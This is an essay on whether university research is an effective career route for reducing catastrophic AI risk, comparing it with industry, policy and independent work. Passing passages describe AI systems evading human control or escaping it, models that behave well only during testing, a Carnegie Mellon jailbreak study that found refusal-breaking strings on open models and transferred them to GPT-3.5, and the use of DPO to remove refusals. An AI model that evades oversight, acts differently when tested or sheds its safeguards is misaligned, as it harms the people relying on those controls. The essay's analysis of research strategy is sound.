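# Is academic research an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk from AI?

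## The question and the four routes

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk that artificial intelligence causes deaths, or a loss of human control, on a very large scale, up to human extinction. People who want to spend their careers reducing that risk can work in a university, in a company that builds AI systems, in or around government, or independently. For strong students the university is often the default, because it rewards what they are already good at and because it seems natural that good research, once public, will make AI safer. That assumption may be true, but it combines several claims. Any of them could be false even if the others are true, and they need different kinds of evidence.

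### How large a catastrophe

The word "catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) sets a low one. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

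Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a much higher threshold when they surveyed 272 experts. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), they counted an outcome as catastrophic if it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such an outcome between 2025 and 2030. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems ranked highest, at 21.5%. A loss of more than $100 billion that killed nobody would also count, so that figure is not the chance of mass death. The catastrophes that matter for the career question are those that would kill more than a million people.

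Loss of control is the less familiar half of the risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this is implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. It would require systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Scientists can study the origins of a harmful propensity at any institution with suitable models. But managers and regulators decide whether a company connects its model to a power grid, and scientists can affect that decision only by persuading them.

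### Four places to work

The academic route is a university career that begins with a doctorate, usually followed by a temporary research post, and then a faculty or research position. One example is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there. The center trains students in AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect and limit the harm when they do not.

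The industry route is research or decision-making inside a company that builds AI systems. Chris Olah, for example, leads Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. The policy route covers governments, regulators, public institutes and think tanks. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, assesses the risks of advanced AI and informs policymakers about them. The independent route is work outside universities, companies and governments, either alone on grants or at a nonprofit such as METR, which tests whether the newest AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Most of these examples come from *AI safety technical research*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their careers. 80,000 Hours strongly recommends this work, so it is not a neutral source.

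People often work across these routes, and it would be hard to say which of the four produced the *International AI Safety Report*. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, lists both a professorship at the Université de Montréal and the nonprofit LawZero among his affiliations. The writing team included people from MIT, Oxford and Stanford, staff of nonprofits, and a lead writer, Stephen Clare, who is listed as "Independent". The UK's AI Security Institute supplied much of the secretariat, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the text.

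For the same reason, being an academic is different from publishing papers. Google DeepMind's safety team, METR and many people with no employer also publish. Professors spend much of the week on teaching, supervision, grant applications and committees, and some advise ministers or campaign. An argument for one of these activities doesn't necessarily support the others.

### How a university career works

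The first step is a PhD, in which a student learns to do original research under a supervisor. 80,000 Hours says it takes four to six years and warns that both the student's learning and quality of life depend on the supervisor, who is hard to judge in advance. Admission is competitive. To get into one of the top 20 programmes in machine learning (the branch of computer science behind current AI), an applicant probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Some applicants spend a year or two as research assistants to reach that level.

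After the doctorate, many researchers take a postdoctoral post, a temporary job in someone else's group that typically lasts one to three years. The next step is a faculty position, and these are scarce. In the United States, they are usually on the tenure track. A new assistant professor has about six years to build a record. The university then reviews it, asks outside experts for their opinion, and either grants tenure, which is a permanent position, or asks the person to leave. Many other countries give permanent posts earlier. Getting from the start of a PhD to tenure tends to take ten to fifteen years, which is long compared with some people's timelines (their estimates of when AI able to cause or prevent a catastrophe will arrive).

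Publication is most of what counts at each rung, and formal publication means peer review. The author submits a paper, and an editor or conference committee sends it to a few other researchers in the field, who are usually unpaid and anonymous. They judge whether it is new, sound and interesting, and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Reviewers rarely rerun the experiments, so peer review shows that a few informed readers found the paper convincing, which is some evidence that its findings are correct but far from a guarantee.

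Scientists in most fields aim to publish in journals, but machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, of which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the most prestigious. This is largely because methods in the field go out of date quickly and conferences are faster. A journal may take a year or more to accept a paper, over several rounds of revision, while a conference has a fixed deadline and gives a decision a few months later. Hiring committees in computer science treat a paper at a leading conference much as biologists treat one in a leading journal. Workshops, which run alongside the conferences, take shorter and more preliminary papers, with lighter review.

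Even a few months is too slow for many authors, so they post a preprint, which is a paper made public before peer review or without it, usually on a free online archive called arXiv. Moderators there check that a submission is a proper scientific paper on a suitable subject, but not that it is right. A preprint can reach readers within days, and anyone with a serious paper can post one, whether or not they belong to a university. This weakens one of the older arguments for an academic career, that scientists needed a university to be read by other scientists. Any advantages the academic route still has must come from other things, such as freedom, students, reputation or time.

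### Claims that people run together

The claim that academic research is a good way to reduce the risk could mean that papers influence outcomes, that a university is a good place to work, or that it is the best place for the person asking. Papers could influence outcomes even if most of the ones that matter come from companies. A university could be a good place to work even if hardly anyone with power reads the papers, because professors also train people and give advice. Even if both claims are true, a particular person might do more good elsewhere, perhaps because she is a gifted engineer who hates writing grant applications, or because she has just received a job offer from a ministry.

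Someone choosing a career needs to know whether the third claim is true, but general evidence does the least to settle it. 80,000 Hours thinks that personal fit probably determines impact more than the type of role does. If so, no ranking of the four routes can be good advice for everyone, though a ranking could still show where the burden of proof lies. Exceptional ability may also change which route is best for a particular person.

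### What would have happened otherwise

Comparing the routes requires estimating the counterfactual impact of each, which is the difference between what happens if a person takes that route and what would have happened otherwise. This depends partly on replaceability, which is how much of the job's work would have been done anyway because the employer would have hired somebody else.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) gives the example of Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. Jobs like hers attract many applicants, so if she declined, someone slightly less effective would take the job and save nine. By taking it, Sophie adds one life saved a week. Similarly, a researcher who produces 10 units of useful work in a job where her replacement would have produced 8 adds 2.

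But the replacement does not vanish. She goes and does something else, and that belongs in the sum:

counterfactual impact = own output − replacement's output + net change in what everyone else produces elsewhere

Suppose the displaced researcher takes a second post that would otherwise have stayed empty, and produces 7 units there. The total is then 2 + 7 = 9. If she instead gets that post ahead of a third researcher who would have produced 6 units there and now leaves the field, the total is 2 + (7 − 6) = 3. If the first employer would have found nobody else suitable, there is no replacement to subtract and the total is 10. The first researcher does the same work in all three cases, but her impact ranges from 3 to 10 depending on which other researchers are available and what they do instead.

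MacAskill allows in a footnote that real cases can be much more complex. Replaceability was one of the main early ideas of 80,000 Hours, which he co-founded. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the organisation apologised for having at times suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. It pointed out that posts do go unfilled and that the top candidate is often much better than the next. It also objected to using the argument to justify taking a harmful job on the grounds that another person would do the harm anyway. Even if half the harm would have happened regardless, the person who takes the job still causes the other half. This warning matters for anyone considering a job that might make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

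How much a university hire adds depends a lot on what the replacement would have cared about. In an organisation devoted to some cause, as the essay *counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* observes, the next-best candidate would probably have had similar values and skills. But for a general faculty post in machine learning, the runner-up may be just as good a scientist and never work on catastrophic risk. If the units count only work that reduces that risk, the runner-up's 8 falls to 1 or 0, and nearly all the risk-reducing work of the person hired is additional. MacAskill's case for well-paid jobs has the same structure, since somebody else would have filled the post but would not have given away two thirds of the salary.

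This is a point in favour of the academic route, and people who dismiss academia as overcrowded tend to miss it. However, it does not apply to posts that a university creates specially for safety research, because the runner-up for such a post shares the aim. It also holds only if the person keeps working on the risk after she is hired, when she will face the same pressures that shaped the runner-up's interests.

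We can't choose between routes without an estimate for each, even if the estimate we have is correct. Suppose an academic post adds 3 units, as calculated above, and the same person would produce only 6 units in a company post. If the company's alternative hire would have produced 1 unit there and would do nothing relevant elsewhere, her taking the company post adds 5 units. She would therefore make more difference in the company, even though she would produce more in the university.

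### Six premises

Put together, the case for academic research as a good choice needs something like the following to be true.

1. The research is useful to those who build AI. One can look for this by tracing the methods in current AI systems back to where they came from, and by testing whether results from the smaller models that universities can afford carry over to larger ones.
2. It reaches the right readers. Citations and download counts bear on this, though weakly. A citation shows that another author mentioned a paper, and it leaves open whether anybody trained a model differently. Asking engineers and officials what they read would be better evidence.
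3. Academic standing persuades people with power. The record of whom governments appoint and consult is relevant here, and so are experiments that present the same message under different credentials.
4. Academic careers leave room for the important problems. Hiring criteria and grant decisions are evidence, as is what professors choose to work on once tenure has made them hard to dismiss.
5. Publishing does not do more harm than good. The evidence is mostly case histories, in which a safety paper also made AI more capable or showed attackers what to do. Each case raises the further question of how soon someone else would have published the same thing.
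6. The benefit comes in time and exceeds that of the alternatives. This requires forecasts of AI progress, histories of how long research took to have an effect, and some estimate of what the same person would have achieved on another route.

Academic research could still reduce risk if some of these six premises failed. A professor whose papers no engineer reads might still do a great deal of good by advising a government (the third premise) or through her students, whose later work does not depend on anyone reading hers. The fifth and sixth premises are harder to do without, because they apply however the research helps. All six can also be partly true. Research can be somewhat useful and reach some of the right people, but moderate shortfalls multiply. If usefulness, reach and timing are each half of what an optimist expects, an eighth of the benefit remains.

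A controlled comparison would test the whole assumption directly, but it is hard to see how anyone could run one. Able people will not let an experimenter assign their careers at random. When they choose for themselves, those who become professors differ from those who join companies in talent, temperament and beliefs about AI, so a difference in results could reflect the people rather than the route. Replaceability would also make the groups affect each other, because each person assigned to a university takes a post from someone who may then join a company. A full comparison would take decades, and the outcome that matters is a catastrophe that either happens to everyone or does not happen, so the groups could not differ on it.

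There is also no agreed substitute for that outcome. Researchers disagree so strongly about which technical approaches can work that 80,000 Hours tells newcomers to expect some colleagues to think their work useless, whatever they choose. Comparing applicants who narrowly won an academic post or fellowship with those who narrowly missed it would avoid some of the self-selection problem, since the two groups should be much alike at the start. But the comparison would still measure papers, citations and later jobs, and the first three premises are about whether those have anything to do with the risk.

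## Whether university research changes how AI systems are built

The history of the methods AI developers use is the most direct evidence of whether university research is useful to them. A new method usually begins as an experiment on a small model, and its inventors post a preprint and perhaps their code. Other researchers then try it on their own models, sometimes within weeks. If it keeps working, engineers at a company compare it with their current method and use it in the next model if it is better or cheaper. Peer review can come at any point, and companies don't wait for it. Most methods get no further than the preprint. Those that do usually save developers money or improve their products, which only sometimes makes the products safer.

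### Two methods that developers adopted

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one of the clearest successes of academic research on chatbots. Stanford researchers introduced it in May 2023, and it simplified how developers train a language model to give answers that people like.

The usual way until then was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of two answers they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by scoring each answer. Through a long process of trial and error, the developer then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers and penalises it for straying too far from its original behaviour. A reliable reward model is hard to train, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, and a poor one can spoil the result.

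Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, let r(x, y) be the reward for that answer, and let β set the strength of the penalty for straying. The best possible trained model π then has an exact formula:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

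Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Under the standard model of preferences, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel, and the developer can calculate the remaining terms from the language model itself. Training adjusts the model until the preferences it implies match the ones people expressed. Suppose β is 1, and the trained model is twice as likely as the original to give the answer people preferred and half as likely to give the other. The ratio between the two changes is 4, so the implied chance that a person prefers the first answer rises from 50% before training to 4/5, or 80%.

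Direct preference optimization (DPO) is much simpler to program than RLHF and more stable in training, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Rafailov and his co-authors at Stanford reported that it did as well as existing methods or better, with almost no tuning. Others soon built on it. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), for example, adapts it to pairs of answers that people find equally good. Developers also adopted it quickly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used DPO for its Zephyr chatbot in October 2023, two months before the Stanford team presented the paper at NeurIPS. Meta used it for Llama 3, released in April 2024, less than a year after the preprint. Meta's engineers wrote that on large models DPO needed less computing power than the usual reinforcement learning algorithm and performed better, especially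 at following instructions. The Stanford experiments had used models that a university could afford, with at most 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the result carried over to the largest Llama 3 model, which had 405 billion, nearly 70 times as many.

It is much less clear that DPO made a catastrophe less likely. On the available evidence, it mainly made good products cheaper to build. DPO trains a model to produce the answers that raters marked as better. A developer can use it to make a model refuse to help with weapons, or to make it more pleasant to talk to, and someone who marks the dangerous answers as better can use it to remove the refusals. Rafailov and colleagues counted it as a benefit that DPO lowers the barrier to training more models on human preferences. They left open how such models behave on inputs unlike their training data, and whether too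 much training makes a model exploit flaws in the preference data instead of giving better answers. Both questions matter a great deal for loss of control, because a model with a real opportunity to escape human control would probably be in a situation its training had not covered.

Stanford's DPO method probably made less difference than its adoption suggests. Google researchers posted SLiC-HF, a method with the same purpose, in the same month. By the end of 2023, developers would most likely have had a substitute for RLHF that used less compute, even without DPO.

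RLHF also has roots in university research. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, published TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program play a game such as Tetris and signals approval or disapproval, and the program learns to predict the person's judgement. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind cited it in 2017 when they trained neural networks on human comparisons. In 2022 OpenAI applied the approach to language models in the work that led to ChatGPT. The case that RLHF reduced risk is stronger than the case for DPO, because RLHF gave developers their first practical way to teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests. But it also turned language models into products that very large numbers of people wanted, and both effects came thirteen years after TAMER.

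Both methods help a system learn what people want from it, which matters commercially as well as for safety. Developers would have much less reason to adopt a method that made a model safer but slower.

### Leech's estimate

Looking only at famous methods may miss much of academia's contribution, because academia is so large that thousands of minor, little-known contributions could add up to a great deal. Gavin Leech argued this in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) and declared a conflict of interest, since he was a PhD student at the time.

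Leech compared the people working deliberately on the control of very advanced AI with academic computer scientists working on AI. Most of the first group were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for this kind of research, and as far as Leech knew only 37 of them worked on the subject full-time. A review of the 2019 literature covered about 110 researchers. He estimated that the second group had between 84,000 and 103,000 people.

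Most of those academics do nothing that bears on catastrophic risk, so Leech applied a filter. He divided AI research into work on capabilities (C) and work on short-term safety (S). Some capabilities work also improves short-term safety (CS), and some short-term safety work also helps with the long-term problem (SL). This gives:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Research on robustness shows how the overlaps arise. A system that fails when its input is noisy is both less useful and less safe, and a way to prevent such failures might still work on far more advanced systems. Leech then assumed that a unit of this indirect work is worth 80% less than a unit of deliberate work. Even so, he concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as that of deliberate work. He was confident that academia's contribution was notable, but not in his particular numbers.

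The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the relevant share and the discount, without settling on a value for either. It starts from Leech's lower figure of 84,000 academics and gives the number of deliberate researchers that the relevant academics would be equivalent to.

| Relevant share of academic AI work | Relevant academics | Equivalent at 80% discount | At 95% discount | At 98% discount |
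|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 420 | 84 | 21 | 8 |
| 2% | 1,680 | 336 | 84 | 34 |
| 5% | 4,200 | 840 | 210 | 84 |

If there were about 100 deliberate researchers, the academics would match them under Leech's discount with a relevant share of only 0.6%. With a 98% discount, the share would have to be about 6%. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, puts safety research at about 2% of all AI research, which may well be too high because its definition of safety is broad. At that share, the academics contribute more than the deliberate group only if the discount is below about 94%.

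Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, thought the discount was higher. In a comment on the post, he put roughly 30% weight on Leech being about right and guessed that deliberate researchers did 70% of the work by value. If 100 people did that 70%, everyone else together did as much as about 43 of them. Divided among 1,680 academics, that makes each worth about 2.5% of a deliberate researcher, a discount of more than 97%.

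His reason was that alignment, making an AI system's goals match what people intend, probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would not help much with its core problems. He also pointed out that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, then two pieces of deliberate alignment work from a single year that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he had come across. But even this short list gives universities too much credit, since it includes adversarial training (2015), and the best-known paper on that from the time came from Google.

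The history of RLHF counts against the strongest version of the objection. Knox and Stone wanted to let ordinary people teach a program without writing code, and their idea contributed to the main method for making chatbots refuse dangerous requests. The objection is more convincing for faults that do not cause problems in ordinary products. If a few stickers on a road sign confuse a self-driving car, its manufacturer has a problem now, so many academics study robustness without thinking about catastrophe. But in 2020, systems that behave well only during testing were not a problem for software companies, and academics in neighbouring fields had little reason to study them.

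80,000 Hours reworked Leech's method a few years later. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) gives a range of 125 to 1,848 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, with a mean of 580. Two estimates that started from lists of organisations gave means of 196 and 267. Leech's method may be counting academics whom the lists miss, but the fifteenfold range makes it hard to be sure.

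For someone choosing a career, how Leech divided his two groups matters more than the discount. He counted deliberate safety work as deliberate even when it was done at a university, and he thought perhaps a third of it was. One of the two pieces of work he singled out, Eric Drexler's report on AI services, came from Oxford. So someone who takes a university post to reduce catastrophic risk is not one of the 84,000, and the discount applies to her only if she drifts into neighbouring topics. If Leech is right, AI safety is less neglected than it looks, which slightly lowers the value of one more researcher anywhere but gives her little reason to prefer either a university or a company.

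### The growth of academic safety research

Leech and a PhD student at the University of Amsterdam both expected academia's share of safety research to grow. In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), the student argued that most people who become interested in the subject will come from universities, because most researchers are there, and that funders would find it normal to fund academics. The student also thought, with less confidence, that academic safety research would grow faster than research in companies.

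Several readers agreed about the numbers but disagreed about their value. One expected academics to work on near-term problems, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb, because conference papers need to demonstrate that something works or offer a theory of something already observed. This reader found it hard to see how anyone could get a dissertation out of aligning a fully autonomous system with the interests of all humans. Another predicted that most of the work would be irrelevant to extinction but that 0.05% of it might be critical, because academia is so big.

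*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to identify safety papers among those accepted at machine learning conferences, and found 2,328. Between 2019 and 2026, the number per year rose more than 100-fold, and safety's share of all accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. About 600 of the papers had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder. MATS, a programme that matches new researchers with mentors, led the most papers (48), followed by Mila, a Montreal institute with close ties to the city's universities (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Many of the roughly 1,700 papers without a verified link presumably came from ordinary university groups.

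It is harder to say whether academia's share has grown, because nobody seems to have published a yearly count that separates universities from everyone else, but headcounts offer a rough check. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, Stephen McAleese (2022) estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers, mostly by going through organisations one at a time, including the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind. Under a later forum post, *What happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety"*, he put the 2025 figure at 600. So the staff of known safety organisations took about three years to double, while conference papers on safety nearly doubled every year on average. Most of the additional authors must have come from outside those organisations, unless the same people began to write far more papers or to describe old topics as safety. McAleese also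 suspected that academic work had grown faster than the new organisations, though he gave no data. The forecast was probably right about the numbers, but the counts don't show whether the sceptics were right about the content.

The apparent size of academic safety research also depends on what counts as safety. According to ETO's *AI safety*, the five biggest producers of safety articles between 2019 and 2024 were Carnegie Mellon (646), Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, MIT and Stanford. The three American universities produced more than 1,500 articles, counting joint ones more than once. A narrower study of research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) found 795 papers on safety and reliability at six American universities, including those three.

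### Papers against citations

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 generative-AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). With help from a language model, the study classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

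The team divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half the paper and half its citations. The universities had produced 3,578 papers on all generative-AI topics, and the companies had produced 1,527. But the companies' papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 per paper, while the universities' papers had 78,858, an average of 22. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

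The totals undercount both companies and academia. The team could not find citation data for OpenAI's main paper on training language models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise the companies' total by more than a tenth, and its citations equal about a sixth of the six universities' total. The academic total covers only six American universities, so it omits Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which rank second and third on ETO's list.

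Strauss and colleagues conclude from the data that companies pay too little attention to the harm AI products do once in use, and that concern about existential risk has pulled research towards speculative dangers. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe may read the same figures differently, because the companies' lead comes mostly from alignment and from testing and evaluation, which bear most directly on loss of control. Universities have their clearest lead in ethics and bias.

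More citations do not necessarily mean a greater reduction in risk. By citations, DPO would rank very high, while a safeguard that a company builds but never describes would not count at all. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations, but also cite more narrowly and favour recent work. The extra citations may simply reflect the audience that well-known companies already have. ETO found that the average safety article has 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general, but this is mainly evidence that the subject is popular with people who write papers.

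Papers written jointly by university and company researchers might be a better sign that academic work reaches developers, because some of the people who build the models helped write them. Such papers are rare. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) examined AI preprints and found that joint papers appeared at roughly 23% to 37% of the rate expected if authors teamed up at random, or 33% to 47% with better data on affiliations. The ratio has stayed fairly stable while the number of papers has grown rapidly. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little joint authorship, but noted that experts move constantly between universities and companies. A good deal of academic knowledge may therefore reach developers through hiring, which citations would not capture.

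### The gap in computing power

Companies dominate alignment research partly because they own the models. Less than ten years ago, a university lab could afford the handful of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI, needed to train a language model. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing and a team of expensive engineers. (Transformer is an AI news site whose main funder also pays for a good deal of safety research.) Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* attributed nearly 90% of 2024's notable models to industry.

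Public computing does not close the gap. The UK's Isambard-AI, one of the most powerful machines available to academics in Europe, has 5,448 GPUs, about a twentieth of Transformer's figure, and many research groups have to share them. Chesterman and Loy (2026) conclude in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities cannot compete at the frontier and should not try. They would prefer academics to become independent judges of other people's claims. This may be good advice, but academics would also need access to the evidence behind those claims.

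Academics do not always test the best models available to them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) is an audit of 18,574 papers in which researchers tested AI models, most of them in medicine or across several disciplines. From mid-2023, the models in the papers were consistently less capable than the best available at the time. Yet of the papers whose main model the audit could identify, 87% mainly used OpenAI's GPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama, and anyone can pay to use the first three. Much of the lag therefore probably comes from slow publication and from researchers staying with the model they started with. Most of these papers are not about safety, but slow publication affects safety papers too.

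Working for a developer does not guarantee access to the best models, because access varies inside companies and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Even so, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers believe they have to join a company to work on them.

### What universities can do without a frontier model

The main reply to the compute problem is that academics can use large models that companies give away instead of training their own. Saurabh Bagchi, a professor at Purdue University, made this case for security research in *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, a two-part essay on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*. Meta, Google and Mistral have all released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and study. Researchers can also fine-tune these models (train them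 a little further for some purpose) at a fraction of the original cost.

With open weights, a researcher can record what happens inside a model as it answers, change it, and look at the effect, which paid access to a closed model does not allow. The practical limit is memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on two common research GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. Even at one byte per parameter, loading one takes thirteen such GPUs, which a well-funded lab can manage but a single student usually cannot.

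Open-weight models are also not far behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, put the lag at about four months, which is short compared with a PhD. If a dangerous tendency comes with general capability, university researchers should be able to study it in an open-weight model a few months after it first appears in a closed one. But the lag measures capability, and equally capable models can behave quite differently if their developers trained them differently.

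In 2023, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University looked for strings of text that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. They developed the strings on small open-weight models, whose internal calculations they could follow, and then tried them on commercial models. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, but hardly ever on Anthropic's Claude 2. A weakness found in an open-weight model can therefore also exist in closed models, but researchers have to test each closed model to know whether it does.

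Developers have made that kind of test easier. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give outside researchers free credit to use their models. The credit lets researchers send questions and read answers, which is enough for much of evaluation, the work of measuring what models can do and how they behave. But it does not let them look inside the models. Strauss and colleagues note that this kind of access often excludes the internals that matter most for safety, and that academic partnerships with more access usually give the company a say over what the researchers publish. Bagchi considers freedom from such control a university's greatest advantage, since professors build their reputations by finding weaknesses that a company's own staff have reasons to leave alone.

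Some research hardly needs a large model. DPO was mostly a page of algebra, and its experiments used models that were small even by the standards of the time. Theory, test design and criticism of other people's evidence also need little computing power. Bagchi argues in the first part of his essay that major advances need imagination more than hardware, and DPO supports this better than his own examples do. His examples are backpropagation (the standard way of training a neural network) and recurrent neural networks, which both became prominent in the 1980s, when nobody had a large cluster. DPO is recent, although it still took a developer with large models to show that it worked at scale.

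### Questions that remain out of reach

Some of the questions that matter most for catastrophic risk, such as how a harmful tendency arises during the training of a frontier model, cannot be answered with an open-weight model or paid API access. An outsider who downloads a finished model rarely gets all its training data or the versions saved during training, and cannot afford to repeat the training with one thing changed. Researchers can run the experiment on a small model and hope that the result carries over, as it did for DPO. But DPO improved a skill that small models already had. A small model that cannot plan an escape from human control is poorly suited to studying how the tendency to attempt one arises.

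Access to a model's weights doesn't show outsiders how well a company's safeguards work in practice, because the weights don't include the company's filters, monitoring or rules about which tools the model can use. According to Strauss and colleagues, only companies can see the logs of what users ask and how the model responds, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms used for fine-tuning, and the results of internal tests. Without these, they say, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claims about safety. They propose that companies share samples of these records with approved academics and give accredited auditors more, with legal protection for both the companies and the researchers.

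Timing is another difficulty. A company can use a new model internally before releasing it, and a model that was going to escape control might do so then. Academics can't test a model they don't know about. With a four-month delay, they also can't help decide whether to release a model next week. The people who can help work for the developer or have its permission to test early, and a professor who wants to do so generally needs a part-time post at the company or a contract with it.

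## Who reads academic papers, preprints and forum posts

An engineer can only use a professor's method if she hears about it, and unless they know each other, she will probably have to read about it. Research has reach, as the term is used here, if people who can act on it read it. These people include engineers who train and test models, managers who decide when to release them, officials who draft rules, and researchers who can build on it.

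Citation counts are a weak guide to who reads a paper, since engineers and officials who act on it rarely write another paper that cites it. Reach also differs from credibility, which is whether readers believe the work.

### The Singularity Institute's debate about journals

People worried about catastrophic risk from AI argued over where to publish long before most machine learning researchers took the subject seriously. The Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to work out how to build a smarter-than-human AI that would remain friendly to humans. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published mostly on the web, and many of its supporters met on LessWrong, a forum he founded.

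In March 2011 one of those supporters, Luke Muehlhauser, argued for publishing in academic journals in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*. He pointed out that the institute had existed for about ten years without publishing in an established peer-reviewed journal. He had read most of the literature on machine ethics and thought it was still behind Yudkowsky's thinking from 2001, partly because the institute had never explained its ideas in language academics used.

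Muehlhauser expected five benefits. Donors would take the institute more seriously, and so would academics. Its staff could answer common questions, such as why not just program an AI to maximise human happiness, with a short paper instead of dozens of interlinked blog posts. Clever people elsewhere would start working on the problem, and critics would find mistakes. The first two benefits concern credibility, but the other three depend on people reading the papers. Muehlhauser gave the example of Gert-Jan Lokhorst, a researcher interested in these questions who had perhaps never heard of Yudkowsky. Even if Lokhorst had, he might not have risked his time on work that had not been peer reviewed.

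Muehlhauser acknowledged that writing for journals takes extra work. He imagined rewriting a 2004 paper in which Yudkowsky proposed giving an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what a person would want with full information, but philosophers already had a large literature on "informed desires". Journal reviewers would expect the author to find that literature, adopt its terms or argue against them, and then do the same for every other concept in the paper.

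By April Muehlhauser had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and had begun to change his mind. In *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011), he listed four reasons against his own proposal:

- Work on websites, such as Yudkowsky's essays and the preprints of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, seemed to get more attention and do more good than work in journals.
- Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise.
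- Authors had to get past biased reviewers and journals that disliked new ideas.
- It was easier to work with, and influence, academics who had already been through all this.

He gave no figures, and the readers who replied had evidence for both sides. One had just read a philosophy dissertation from Rutgers that named three inspirations: John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and something Yudkowsky had put online in 2001. Another found on Google Scholar that Yudkowsky's two chapters in an academic book had overtaken his much older web tutorial on probability in citations.

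In December Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, explained his change of mind to supporters in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. His list there left out the point about working through established academics and added delay, which he put at four months to two years. He also said that most of an author's work came after a journal had accepted the article, when the important ideas were already on paper and only tweaking remained. Someone who wanted tenure had to put up with this, he said, but the institute wanted to solve hard problems quickly.

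His main example was the Polymath Project. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers described an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers became confident they had solved a harder version of the problem. This is good evidence that a blog can be faster than a journal, but it isn't an argument against universities, because Gowers and Terence Tao, who joined on the first day, were both professors and winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. A less famous blogger might have waited a long time for the first comment. Mathematicians can also check one another's steps, which is much harder when the question is how a future AI would behave.

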